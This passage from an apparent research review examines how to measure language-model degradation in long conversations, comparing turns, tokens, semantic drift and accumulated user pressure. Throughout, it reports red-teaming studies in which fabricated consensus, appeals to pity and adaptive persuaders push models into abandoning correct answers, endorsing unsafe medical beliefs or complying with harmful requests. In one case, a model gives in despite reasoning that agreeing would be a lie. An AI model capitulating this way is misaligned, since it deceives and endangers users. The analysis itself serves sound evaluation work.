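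*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the models play 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. They computed the difference between the average across the roles and the models' default activations, recorded when they behave as ordinary assistants. This difference defines a line, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position on it indicates how close the model is to its default behavior.

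The researchers ran conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to their default in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or asked philosophical questions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other language models played the user. The number of turns alone therefore did not show how far a model had moved from its default.

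To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages and used the embeddings to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends more strongly on the latest message than on the model's previous position.

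Even a very strong effect of messages on the model's position could produce the 10 percent figure. Suppose the latest message completely determined the model's position, and positions at consecutive turns had a correlation of 0.8 because users tend to stay on a topic. In a simple linear model, the latest message would then explain exactly 10 percent of the variation in the changes, because each change also depends on the starting position, and the latest message gives limited information about that.

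If a model's behavior depends mostly on the current topic, a conversation could pass through a dozen topics and return to the first with little lasting effect, and a single message could take the model far from its default. An evaluator would then do better to plot behavior against what the current message is about than against the total distance the conversation has moved. This isn't a measure of length, because the value can fall as well as rise, but it would still be informative for behavior that comes and goes.

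Earlier turns may still affect the model indirectly, by changing what the user writes. People seldom open a conversation with the kind of message they write after ten turns of encouragement, and Lu and colleagues note that each message depends on its context. Their regression can't show whether the same message would have had the same effect at turn 1. To find out, an evaluator would have to send identical messages after different histories.

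Position on the axis also only partly measures harm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, and the demon gave more harmful replies, so even distance measured inside the model misses something important if it ignores direction.

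### How the embedding model changes the distance

All of these distances depend on the embedding model. The same step may measure 0.4 with one model and 0.2 with another, so a threshold such as "failures begin after a path length of 3" means little without the name of the embedding model. Li and colleagues used only one embedding model, and it's unclear how much their hazard ratios would change with another.

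Ozmen and Majumdar tried two very different ways to represent a message. The first uses the words the message contains and gives more weight to rare ones. "How do I treat a burn?" and "What helps scalded skin?" have no words in common, so this method puts them as far apart as it can. The second is a modern neural embedding model, which should place them close together. With conversations of equal length, the prediction scores from the two methods differed by at most 0.05, but the predictions relied on different features. Path length was important in most runs with the neural embeddings and in few or none with the word-based ones. A team that used only one method could therefore get a sound prediction score but misidentify the reasons for it.

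Two embedding models can always place the same one of two messages closer to a third and still differ on which conversation is longer. Suppose one conversation has steps of 0.5 and 0.1 and another has two steps of 0.35. The second is longer, at 0.7 compared with 0.6. If another embedding model gives the square of each distance, the steps keep the same order by size, but the first conversation is longer, at 0.26 compared with 0.245.

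The measured distance also depends on whose messages are included. Li and colleagues measured steps between the user's messages only, while Ozmen and Majumdar also included the model's replies. Including replies captures changes of subject by the model, but a model that begins to ramble will also lengthen the path. The distance would then be partly a symptom of the failure, as token counts are when a model repeats itself. Counting only the user's messages reduces this problem, although a user may also change the subject because the model has started to fail.

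Even the sign of an effect can be unclear. Gooding and Grefenstette write that users were more satisfied with more cohesive conversations. They define cohesion as a similarity, but its coefficient in their table is negative. The text and table would agree if they had entered cohesion as a distance. Another team needs to know whether the measure was a similarity or a distance, along with the embedding model, its version, the text that was embedded and the distance formula.

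Better embeddings would not solve every problem, because a user can put pressure on a model without changing the meaning of the conversation. When the user in *Firm or Fickle?* asks "Are you sure?" for the eighth time in a row, the message has the same embedding as the previous seven, so the path length has not changed since the first.

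## Adding up user pressure

A pressure clock counts those eight messages as eight objections and a pasted manual as none. It would be the right clock if models gave way because the user wants a different answer, regardless of the conversation's length. Researchers commonly trace this tendency to give way to training on human ratings, which can reward agreement over accuracy. If each objection makes agreement a little more likely, an evaluator should add them up.

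### From messages to a number

The simplest method is to count the user's objections, as in the earlier dispute over one fact. But "Are you sure?" then counts as much as a page of invented expert testimony.

A graded scale gives each type of message a weight, such as 1 for mild doubt and 2 for a counterargument. Adding these weights assumes that two expressions of mild doubt exert as much pressure as one counterargument. Evaluators often know only which type is stronger, which isn't enough to justify that assumption.

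The evaluator can also have a second language model, the judge, score the pressure in each user message, for instance from 0 to 4. This works for unplanned messages, but the scores depend on which model is the judge and how much of the conversation it is given. If it is given only the current message, it cannot distinguish the eighth "Are you sure?" from the first.

Old objections may also matter less than recent ones. If w₍i₎ is the weight of the user's message at turn i, the pressure at turn t is

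P(t) = w₍t₎ + λw₍t−1₎ + λ²w₍t−2₎ + … + λ^(t−1)w₁

The decay factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At each new turn, the evaluator multiplies the previous value of P by λ and adds the weight of the new message. P is the running total of all the weights when λ is 1, and only the weight of the latest message when λ is 0. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message, which would suit a low λ.

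Suppose a user sends messages with weights 1, 1 and 2, followed by five neutral ones.

| Turn | Weight of the message | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.44 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.13 | 0 |

With a factor of 0.8, the pressure P halves about every three turns once the user stops objecting. If the user sends an objection of weight 1 at every turn, P levels off near 5, while the running total keeps rising. P can fall when the factor is below 1, so, like semantic displacement, P can't be the time axis of a survival curve.

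### The same challenge ten times

*Jagged Judges* (2026), published by Meta in August, compares several levels of user pressure on the same material. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged questions such as whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a person had written a text. A simulated user then disputed the verdict. To express mild doubt, the user asked the model to reconsider, and to make a counterargument, the user gave reasons for the opposite verdict. To invoke expert authority, the user attributed those reasons to an experienced specialist. To fabricate consensus, the user claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed and gave an argument from each.

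The user sent the same type of challenge up to ten times. In another condition, the user rotated through all four types in random order, and in a further one, a second model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each time. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed. On the five-point scale, the researchers generally counted a verdict as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

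| Challenge | Two options, after 1 | Two options, after 10 | Five-point scale, after 1 | Five-point scale, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Fabricated consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| All four, random order | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

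Repeating mild doubt, counterarguments or appeals to expert authority had almost no further effect after the second challenge, and the effect of fabricated consensus leveled off around the fourth. A single message of fabricated consensus changed more verdicts than ten repetitions of any of the weaker challenges, so counting challenges would rank these conversations in the wrong order of user pressure.

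Weights can't fully repair this. When a user repeats a message of weight w, the pressure after n challenges is

P = w × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(n−1))

The type with the larger weight should stay ahead at every n, whatever the decay factor. In the table, counterarguments are ahead of mild doubt after one challenge and behind it after ten, on both scales. The final gaps are under three percentage points and might be due to chance, but if they are real, no fixed pair of weights can reproduce this reversal.

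The adaptive persuader made progress throughout. On average across the two scales, the judge kept about 80 percent of its verdicts after the first message and about 50 percent after the tenth. Perhaps a message adds pressure only if it contains something new, in which case an exact repetition should get a lower weight than the original. But the persuader also tailored its arguments to the judge's reasoning, so novelty may not be the whole explanation.

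*Jagged Judges* also reports higher figures for the adaptive persuader, 62 to 91 percent depending on the task. These figures count a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it, each in its own conversation. The material was also mostly borderline. On an unfiltered sample for one task, the non-adaptive challenges changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts.

A changed verdict can be an improvement, since the user may be right. Where the correct label was known, 56 to 63 percent of the changes under non-adaptive challenges moved away from it, as did 70 percent under the adaptive persuader.

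### Twenty-four challenges from a persistent user

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) continued the pressure for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that contain a factual error, such as the belief that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight, and 100 requests for advice that take a stereotype for granted. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely believed the false claim. After each reply from the tested model, it picked one of 24 tactics and wrote a one-sentence challenge. The researchers instructed it never to reuse an argument.

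A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 5 acted as judge and scored every reply from 0 to 4, with 4 for firmly holding the correct position and 0 for asserting the false claim as a general truth. A score of 0 counted as a collapse and ended the conversation. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies. The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed in tests run in July 2026.

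| Model | Factual errors, by turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 | 20 |

In each row for factual errors, 2 to 8 collapses happened at turn 1, when the model didn't know the correct answer and the user had not yet objected. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged its own replies, which may have affected its score.

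Short tests clearly miss failures. On the stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses by turn 5 but 20 by turn 25. Tang and colleagues conclude that collapse rates increase with conversation length, but the share of conversations that have ever collapsed can't go down. The hazard, meaning the share of surviving conversations that collapse in the next five turns, did fall. Claude Sonnet 5 had survived 58 conversations about factual errors at turn 5, and 20 of them (34 percent) collapsed in the next five turns. Its hazard in the following five-turn blocks was 21, 7 and 7 percent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the four figures were 27, 15, 11 and 17 percent.

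If pressure accumulated and more pressure always meant more risk, the hazard for each question should have risen. The overall hazard could still fall because the questions on which the model was easiest to sway dropped out early. The simulated user may also have used its best arguments first.

The scores for individual replies are harder to reconcile with a running total. In 26 of its conversations about factual errors, Claude Sonnet 5 never collapsed, but its position weakened markedly at some point in each one. Tang and colleagues counted a weakening when two replies in a row scored 1 or lower, or when the score fell by at least two points from a recent high. The model recovered while the user was still objecting, so its behavior improved even as the total number of objections rose.

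Forgetting explains few of the collapses. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83 percent of its collapses on factual errors. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share was 50 percent, counting only collapses where it produced any reasoning. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek held firm at turn 9 and gave in at turn 12, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. These results support the pressure clock over explanations in which the model loses the relevant fact in a long context, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer.

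The experiment also shows that the number of objections is a poor measure of user pressure. When the user followed fixed scripts with four follow-ups, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 20 percent of the factual errors by turn 5. With four objections from the adaptive user, this rose to 50 percent. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, 75 percent of conversations had collapsed by turn 25 instead of 92 percent. *Jagged Judges* also found that results depended on the persuader. GPT-5.4 changed 62 percent of verdicts given by other companies' models, while Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 36 percent.

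### Five messages in a fixed order

Writing the user's messages in advance avoids differences between simulated users. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-turn dialogues in which a patient holds an unsafe medical belief, and a physician reviewed the intended safe answers. They tested 20 model configurations, mostly small or open-weight ones but also GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with four system prompts, for a total of 48,000 conversations. They deliberately made the later messages more forceful.

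| Turn | Patient's message | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Articles or videos agree | 73.4% |
| 5 | Direct demand for agreement | 75.7% |

Unsafe agreement fell by almost 20 percentage points at turn 3, despite the additional pressure. A running total of positive weights can never fall. With decay, P is lower at turn 3 than at turn 2 only if

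w₃ < (1 − λ) × w₂

A factor of 0.8 would require giving the appeal to friends and family less than a fifth of the weight of the appeal to personal experience, which contradicts the order of strength the researchers intended.

The drop looks different when measured by safe replies, because 46.3 percent of replies at turn 3 were ambiguous, neither supporting the belief nor clearly rejecting it. Clearly safe replies fell from 84.3 percent at turn 1 to 19.9 percent at turn 2 and 14.7 percent at turn 3, and the study's overall averages imply about 14 percent for the last two turns. By this measure the models never recovered, and nearly all of the decline came with the first push. An evaluator fitting weights to safe replies would therefore give a large weight to the personal experience at turn 2 and almost none to anything after it. Fitting them to unsafe agreement would give turn 4 a large weight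 too.

In 18.3 percent of conversations, the model gave no unsafe agreement at turn 1, agreed at turn 2, stopped at turn 3, and agreed again at turns 4 and 5. Every dialogue used the same order, with the appeal to friends and family third, so it's impossible to tell whether such appeals are weak or whether any third message would have had less effect. Shuffling the messages would separate the two explanations.

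These experiments also provide almost no information about the decay factor, because in *Jagged Judges*, *SPINE* and *MedPRESS* the user pushes at every turn after the model's first answer. To test whether pressure fades, an evaluator would have to put a break between objections, for instance three objections, five neutral messages and then a fourth objection. If the fourth objection works as well as it does without the break, the earlier pressure has lasted.

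### Weights that change with the setting

A table of weights would be most useful if evaluators could use the same one for different tests, but Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found in *Talked Out of the Truth* that even the ranking of the weights can change. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about images such as clock faces and pathology slides. The user suggested a wrong answer either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered correctly. The paper calls the later suggestion "multi-turn", but the user pushed only once in either case.

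When the suggestion came with the question, claims of authority had more effect than claims that others agreed. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer in 45 percent of cases with claims of authority and 40 percent with claims that others agreed. When the suggestion followed the model's answer, claims that others agreed had more effect, at 41 percent compared with 35 percent. The researchers found the same reversal in the models' reasoning, and it was statistically significant in both settings.

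In the final answers, the kind of pressure that worked more often changed between the two settings only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. In both settings, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave in more often to authority, and Mistral Small 4 gave in more often to social pressure. Someone who estimated the weights from one of these models could therefore rank the two kinds of pressure wrongly for another.

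The most effective message in both settings was a flat statement of the wrong answer, without any appeal to experts or other people. Messages in which the user expressed great confidence were among the least effective. A scale that rises from plain assertion to confidence to authority would therefore have ranked these messages badly. Islam and colleagues also rewrote each message three ways and tested these versions alongside the question. Plain assertion and authority remained the strongest, while the order of the weaker types was partly uncertain.

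Supporting evidence can even change the direction of the effect. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. The user made a false claim and cited no source, one invented source, or an invented expert consensus. As in the image experiment, the claim came either with the question or as a single challenge after a correct answer.

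| When the user made the claim | No source | One invented source | Invented consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 1.99% | 2.53% | 3.08% |
| After a correct answer | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

The percentages are the share of replies that endorsed the false claim. Invented evidence roughly doubled the odds of endorsement when it came with the question and roughly halved them when it came after the answer. A sum of user pressure would therefore have to give the same evidence a positive weight in the first setting and a negative weight in the second.

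Ping and colleagues suggest that a model has more opportunity to examine a source when it has already answered the medical question. In the reasoning of two models they analyzed, 24 percent of sentences assessed the user and the user's evidence when a challenge followed the model's answer, compared with 18 percent when everything arrived together. This is a correlation, and the two rows of the table measure slightly different things. The second row includes only trials in which the model initially answered correctly, while the first includes questions the model might have got wrong anyway.

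The averages again hide differences between models. After a correct answer, one invented source raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B gave in from 7.9 to 12.6 percent, but lowered Mistral-Small-24B's from 14.8 to 4.6 percent. The user's claimed profession also mattered, though not in order of seniority. After a correct answer, the odds of a model giving in to a physician were 2.6 times as high as to a layperson, compared with 2.2 times for a medical student and only 1.2 times for a nurse.

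Even within one study, a weight that fits one set of questions may not fit another. In *SPINE*, plain disagreement preceded a drop in the strength of the model's position 24.5 percent of the time for factual errors and 20.3 percent for stereotypes. Arguing that the false belief was the more hopeful view preceded a drop 38.5 percent of the time for factual errors but 13.7 percent for stereotypes. This appeal would therefore need a higher weight than plain disagreement for factual errors and a lower one for stereotypes. Appeals to pity preceded a drop more often than either, at 80 percent for factual errors and 64 percent for stereotypes.

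An evaluator can still use weights within a single test, as long as the model, the questions and the position of the challenge stay the same. In any other setting, the evaluator has to measure the weights again.

### When measured pressure falls or stays at zero

Models can also get worse while the measured pressure goes down. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on two harmful requests, with each model also playing the persistent user against itself. Depending on the model and the request, 85 to 100 percent of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 percent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 percent of 51st replies (message 101).

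The same automated classifier rated the user's messages, which became safer on the whole as the conversation went on, while the model's replies became less safe. If replies depended only on how harmful the latest message was, they should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis, who ran the study, suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions remained in the context and made further concessions more likely. If so, a decay factor close to 0 would be wrong, although the model's own concessions could keep their effect even if the user's pressure had faded.

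Salmani and Lewis caution that the rating measures explicit harmfulness, not how effectively a message pushes the model. A harmless-looking follow-up can continue a harmful request by referring back to it. An evaluator who used these ratings as weights would report falling pressure even if the user was pushing as hard as ever. A judge that scored each message using the whole conversation and the user's goal would be less likely to make this mistake. The experiment also relied on a single classifier. Because turns, text and earlier replies accumulated together, it can't show which of them caused the decline.

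Other changes happen without pressure. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue, gave them a task, and asked again. In some tasks, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them for ten rounds. In others, the models read documents of up to 80,000 words or researched a topic on the web. The table shows how often the stated position changed. The persuasion column is for a persuader who relied on factual information.

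| Model | Persuasion | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

For GPT-5, persuasion produced more than five times as many changes as reading, as a pressure clock would predict. But Grok 4 changed more than a quarter of its positions from reading alone, with no user pressure. A document that argues for a political view can influence a model without anyone demanding agreement. For the two conservative books tested, longer excerpts generally led to more changes, so a token count may describe this effect better than pressure does.

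The columns are only roughly comparable, because the persuasion and debate tasks used moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading and research tasks used political questions. Some answers would also have changed without any task. In *Jagged Judges*, 2 to 9 percent of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. GPT-5's 1.7 percent after web research is no larger than that.

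The shape of the curve also depended on what Geng and colleagues measured. As persuasion went from two rounds to ten, most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions came early. The models' choices in practical tasks, where each option implied a position, kept changing as the conversation grew longer. An evaluator who asked only for opinions might conclude that the pressure had stopped working after a few rounds.

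### A user who pushes harder when the model resists

Adaptive users make pressure more realistic, but they also let the model's behavior determine how much pressure it receives. *Jagged Judges* used an adaptive persuader instructed to escalate, as many people do, whenever the judge dismissed a point. The strongest messages then go mainly to models that have already resisted earlier ones, which makes those messages look less effective than they are.

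Suppose a user disputes 100 answers. The model will never give up 50 of them. On each of the other 50, a mild objection has a 60 percent chance of making the model give up its answer, and a forceful one has an 80 percent chance. The user starts with a mild objection and sends a forceful one only if the model keeps its answer.

| Objection | Conversations that received it | Model gave in | Apparent success rate |
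|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Forceful | 70 | 16 | 23% |

The forceful objection seems less effective, although it would have worked better in any conversation where the model could be moved. Both percentages are already hazards, so calculating hazards does not remove the error. The same was true for the earlier user who became forceful when the model wavered.

The success rates of the tactics in *SPINE* have this problem. The simulated user chose each tactic after reading the model's last reply, and the instructions for appealing to anger describe someone who has explained the point several times and is tired of being stonewalled. Anger therefore suits conversations in which the model has been holding firm, and a firm position has more room to weaken than one that has already weakened. On factual errors, 72 percent of angry messages preceded a drop, but this figure may reflect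 the timing of the anger as well as its effect.

Adding up pressure also makes models harder to compare. GPT-5.6 Terra resisted for longer than Gemini 3.1 Pro in *SPINE*, so it faced more challenges, and probably different ones. Its lower collapse rate is still a fair summary of how it did against this particular user. But plotting both models against a pressure score would compare different mixtures of tactics, even where the scores were equal.

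To measure the effect of each type of message, an evaluator can choose the type at random before every turn and let the simulated user adapt only the wording. Among the conversations still running at a given turn, forceful messages are then equally common whether the model has been holding its position or wavering. The evaluator also has to compare messages at the same turn, because conversations in which the model is easily swayed are less common at later turns. This still doesn't separate the effect of pressure from the effects of turns and tokens.

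## Experiments that separate the clocks

In most collections of conversations, as in the dispute over one fact, turns, tokens and objections rise together, so we can't tell from the data which of them makes a model worse. If every turn has about 300 tokens, for example, the token count is always about 300 times the turn count, and the two measures give nearly the same information.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 3 percentage points per turn in such conversations. An analyst could try to divide the fall between turns and tokens by fitting

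accuracy = a − b × turns − c × tokens

With 300 tokens in every turn, this becomes

accuracy = a − (b + 300c) × turns

We can only tell from the data that b + 300c = 3. Turns might cause the whole decline (b = 3, c = 0), or tokens might (b = 0, c = 0.01). Each turn might also lower the score by 6 points while every 100 tokens raise it by 1 (b = 6, c = −0.01).

Message lengths vary, so a regression can estimate b and c separately, but the estimates may be very imprecise. If turns and tokens have correlation r, the variance of each estimate is 1 / (1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For r = 0.95 this factor is about 10, so the analyst needs about ten times as many conversations for the same precision. For r = 0.99 it is about 50. People also choose how much they write, and their choice may depend on the task. Someone who sends 1,000 tokens per turn may be pasting in code,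 while someone who sends 50 may be chatting, so an apparent effect of length could be an effect of the task.

When lengths vary enough, the clocks can give clearly different results. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, scores were stable between 3 and 8 turns, but scores for self-coherence fell as the user's audio got longer in the same 452 conversations. Self-coherence means standing by earlier statements unless there is a good reason to change them. The average pass rate across all the models, which included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-4o Audio Preview, fell from 33.3 percent when the user had spoken for up to a minute to 20.0 percent when the user had spoken for three to five minutes. The paper measures audio in minutes because each model splits audio into tokens differently.

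For self-coherence, the amount of audio therefore looks like a better clock than the number of turns. But nobody set either length in advance. The speakers talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it made a mistake, so the number of turns partly reflects how well that model was doing. The longer recordings may also contain more complex questions. To rule out both problems, an evaluator has to choose the lengths.

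### Setting the clocks independently

Four conversations are enough to vary turns and tokens separately.

| Conversation | Turns | Tokens per turn | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| B | 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| C | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| D | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

To add user pressure, the evaluator makes two versions of each of the four conditions, which gives eight. Every conversation opens with a factual question and a prewritten correct answer. In one version, the user disputes that answer in each of the last four turns, while in the other, the user sends neutral messages of the same length in those turns. The evaluator then asks the question again and scores the model's new answer. The objections have the same wording wherever they appear, and the extra tokens in the longer turns come from harmless text in the prewritten replies.

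| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | turns, objections | total tokens |
| B with C | total tokens, objections | turns |
| A with C, B with D | tokens per turn, objections | turns and total tokens |
| No objections with four objections | turns, total tokens | pressure |

If tokens are the right clock, the model should fail equally often in B and C. If turns are, A should match B, and C should match D. If only pressure matters, the four conversations without objections should all fail at one rate, and the four with objections at another. An evaluator who lets a test run longer is comparing A with C, which can't distinguish turns from tokens because both increase.

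This kind of experiment, called a factorial design, can also show whether the clocks interact. If the objections raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points in A and by 30 in D, then length makes the model easier to sway, and a test of pressure in short conversations would badly underestimate the risk in long ones.

The design also uses conversations efficiently. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 50 and 60 percent, an evaluator needs about 390 conversations on each side of the comparison. All eight conditions contribute to the test of objections, so about 100 conversations in each are enough. Comparing B with C uses only four conditions, so it needs about 195 in each.

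Even here, the evaluator can't change the number of turns alone. C has more turns than B, but its turns are also shorter because the total is the same. If the model does worse in C, short turns could be the reason. The neutral text in B and D also dilutes the objections. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from length by repeating the relevant passage. The grid also leaves out semantic distance. To include it, an evaluator could write the neutral text in two versions, one on the subject of the question and one on other subjects, which would double the conditions to sixteen.

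### The same token budget in more turns

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared B with C on a small scale in *MT-PINGEVAL*. They had pairs of language models play cooperative games in which each player has information the other can't see. In one game, each player sees one image, and together they answer a question about both, such as whether one image shows a bowl on a bedroom table and the other a paper towel on a cafeteria table.

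Each player could write up to 128 tokens in total. The researchers varied how many messages the pair could send, from 2 to 16, so the limit on each message ranged from 128 tokens down to 16. They call each message a turn, but a turn usually means one message from each side, and by that count the conversations had one to eight turns.

Eisenstein and colleagues argue that scores should never fall as the number of messages rises, because players can always split one long message into several short ones and can also react to each other. But in the two-image game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 61.5 percent with 2 messages to 58.8 percent with 16 when it reasoned before writing. Without this reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2 to 59.3 percent. With 1,000 dialogues per setting, the fall could easily be chance, but the rise is less likely to be. More turns did not have a consistent effect,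 even for the same model on the same task.

The 128-token budget covered only the text that the players exchanged, not their reasoning. A model that reasons before every message can therefore write far more in total with eight messages than with one.

In the image selection games, one player described a picture and the other had to find it among several. Every model did worse with more and shorter messages, which looks like better evidence for a turn clock, but the low scores may come from guessing too early with too little information. The models often left most of their messages unused. When the players could exchange 16 messages about photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro ended the game after fewer than four on average. At 16 tokens per message, that is fewer than 64 of the 256 tokens available to the pair. The researchers kept the total token limit fixed, but the amount the models actually wrote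 fell.

In another game, the players had to find the one person who appeared in both of their databases, and scores rose substantially with more messages. Much of this improvement came from having more guesses. At 16 messages, a simple program that guessed a random person in each message outscored every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Extra turns can therefore raise scores by giving a model more chances to succeed, and they also make a failure more likely when the evaluator is waiting for a first error.

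Eisenstein and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash with every combination of message count and message length, a design similar to the grid above but without the objections. Allowing more messages of the same maximum length increased the total budget but did not consistently help in the three image games. It did help Gemini 3.5 Flash work out which of two chess positions came earlier in a game.

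These experiments measure how well models cooperate, not whether they degrade. A dialogue of 256 tokens is also shorter than many single chatbot replies. The results are a useful warning about fixed budgets, but they are little evidence of how a model behaves at the hundredth turn of a chat.

### The same request in one turn or several

An evaluator can hold constant the information the user provides instead of the number of tokens. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals over the following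 turns how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

A model might do worse on the split version because the rewording lost some information. To test this, Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces as a bulleted list in a single message. Across 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores on the list averaged 4.9 percent lower than on the original instructions. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores were 39 percent lower. Rewording therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

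Two other things changed along with the number of turns, so the number of turns is not necessarily the explanation. The model's replies made the conversation longer in tokens, and the model saw the question before it had the facts. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily.

They tested the number of turns more directly by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two pieces, and finer splitting made no major difference. If each turn did additional damage, eight pieces should have been clearly worse than two. For these tasks, whether the first message was complete seems to matter more than how many messages followed it.

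Another experiment added a final turn in which the user repeated all the pieces together. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The conversations in the last row had more turns and more tokens than those in the second row, yet the models did better. If performance fell as either turns or tokens increased, the models should have done worse. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempt, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

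Comparing the first and last rows is more informative about the effect of history. The final request contains the same information in both, but in the last row it follows a conversation in which the model may already have made wrong guesses. With that history, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The true effect is probably larger, since the models with a history had earlier chances to succeed.

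The models also became more erratic, which average scores don't show. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. Splitting the instructions lowered the score of a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) by 16 percent on average, but more than doubled the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. An evaluator who compares two clocks with only one run per condition could easily mistake this variation for an effect of length.

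### Unrelated turns before the same task

If turns or tokens degrade a model by themselves, irrelevant conversation should degrade it too. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested this with programming tasks. They rewrote each task as three requests and checked whether the resulting code worked and was secure. In the "expansion" version, for example, the user first asks for a function that runs a system command, then one that accepts a single argument, and finally one that accepts any number of arguments.

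In the comparison version, the first two requests came from unrelated programming tasks, and the third contained the complete original task. o4-mini wrote correct and secure code 58 percent of the time with this history, 56.8 percent when it received the task alone, and 38.7 percent in the expansion version.

The unrelated conversations had as many turns as the related ones and about twice as many tokens (roughly 566 compared with 277), and they probably moved further in meaning. But only the related conversations did much harm to o4-mini, so none of the three clocks (turns, tokens and semantic distance) can explain the result. Smaller models may be more sensitive to length, since Qwen3 8B lost about 6 points after unrelated turns and 12 in the expansion version.

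Rawal and colleagues also checked whether the three steps were simply harder than the original task. They put all three requests in one long message that told the model to do them in order.

| Model | Original task | Three steps in one message | Three steps over three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

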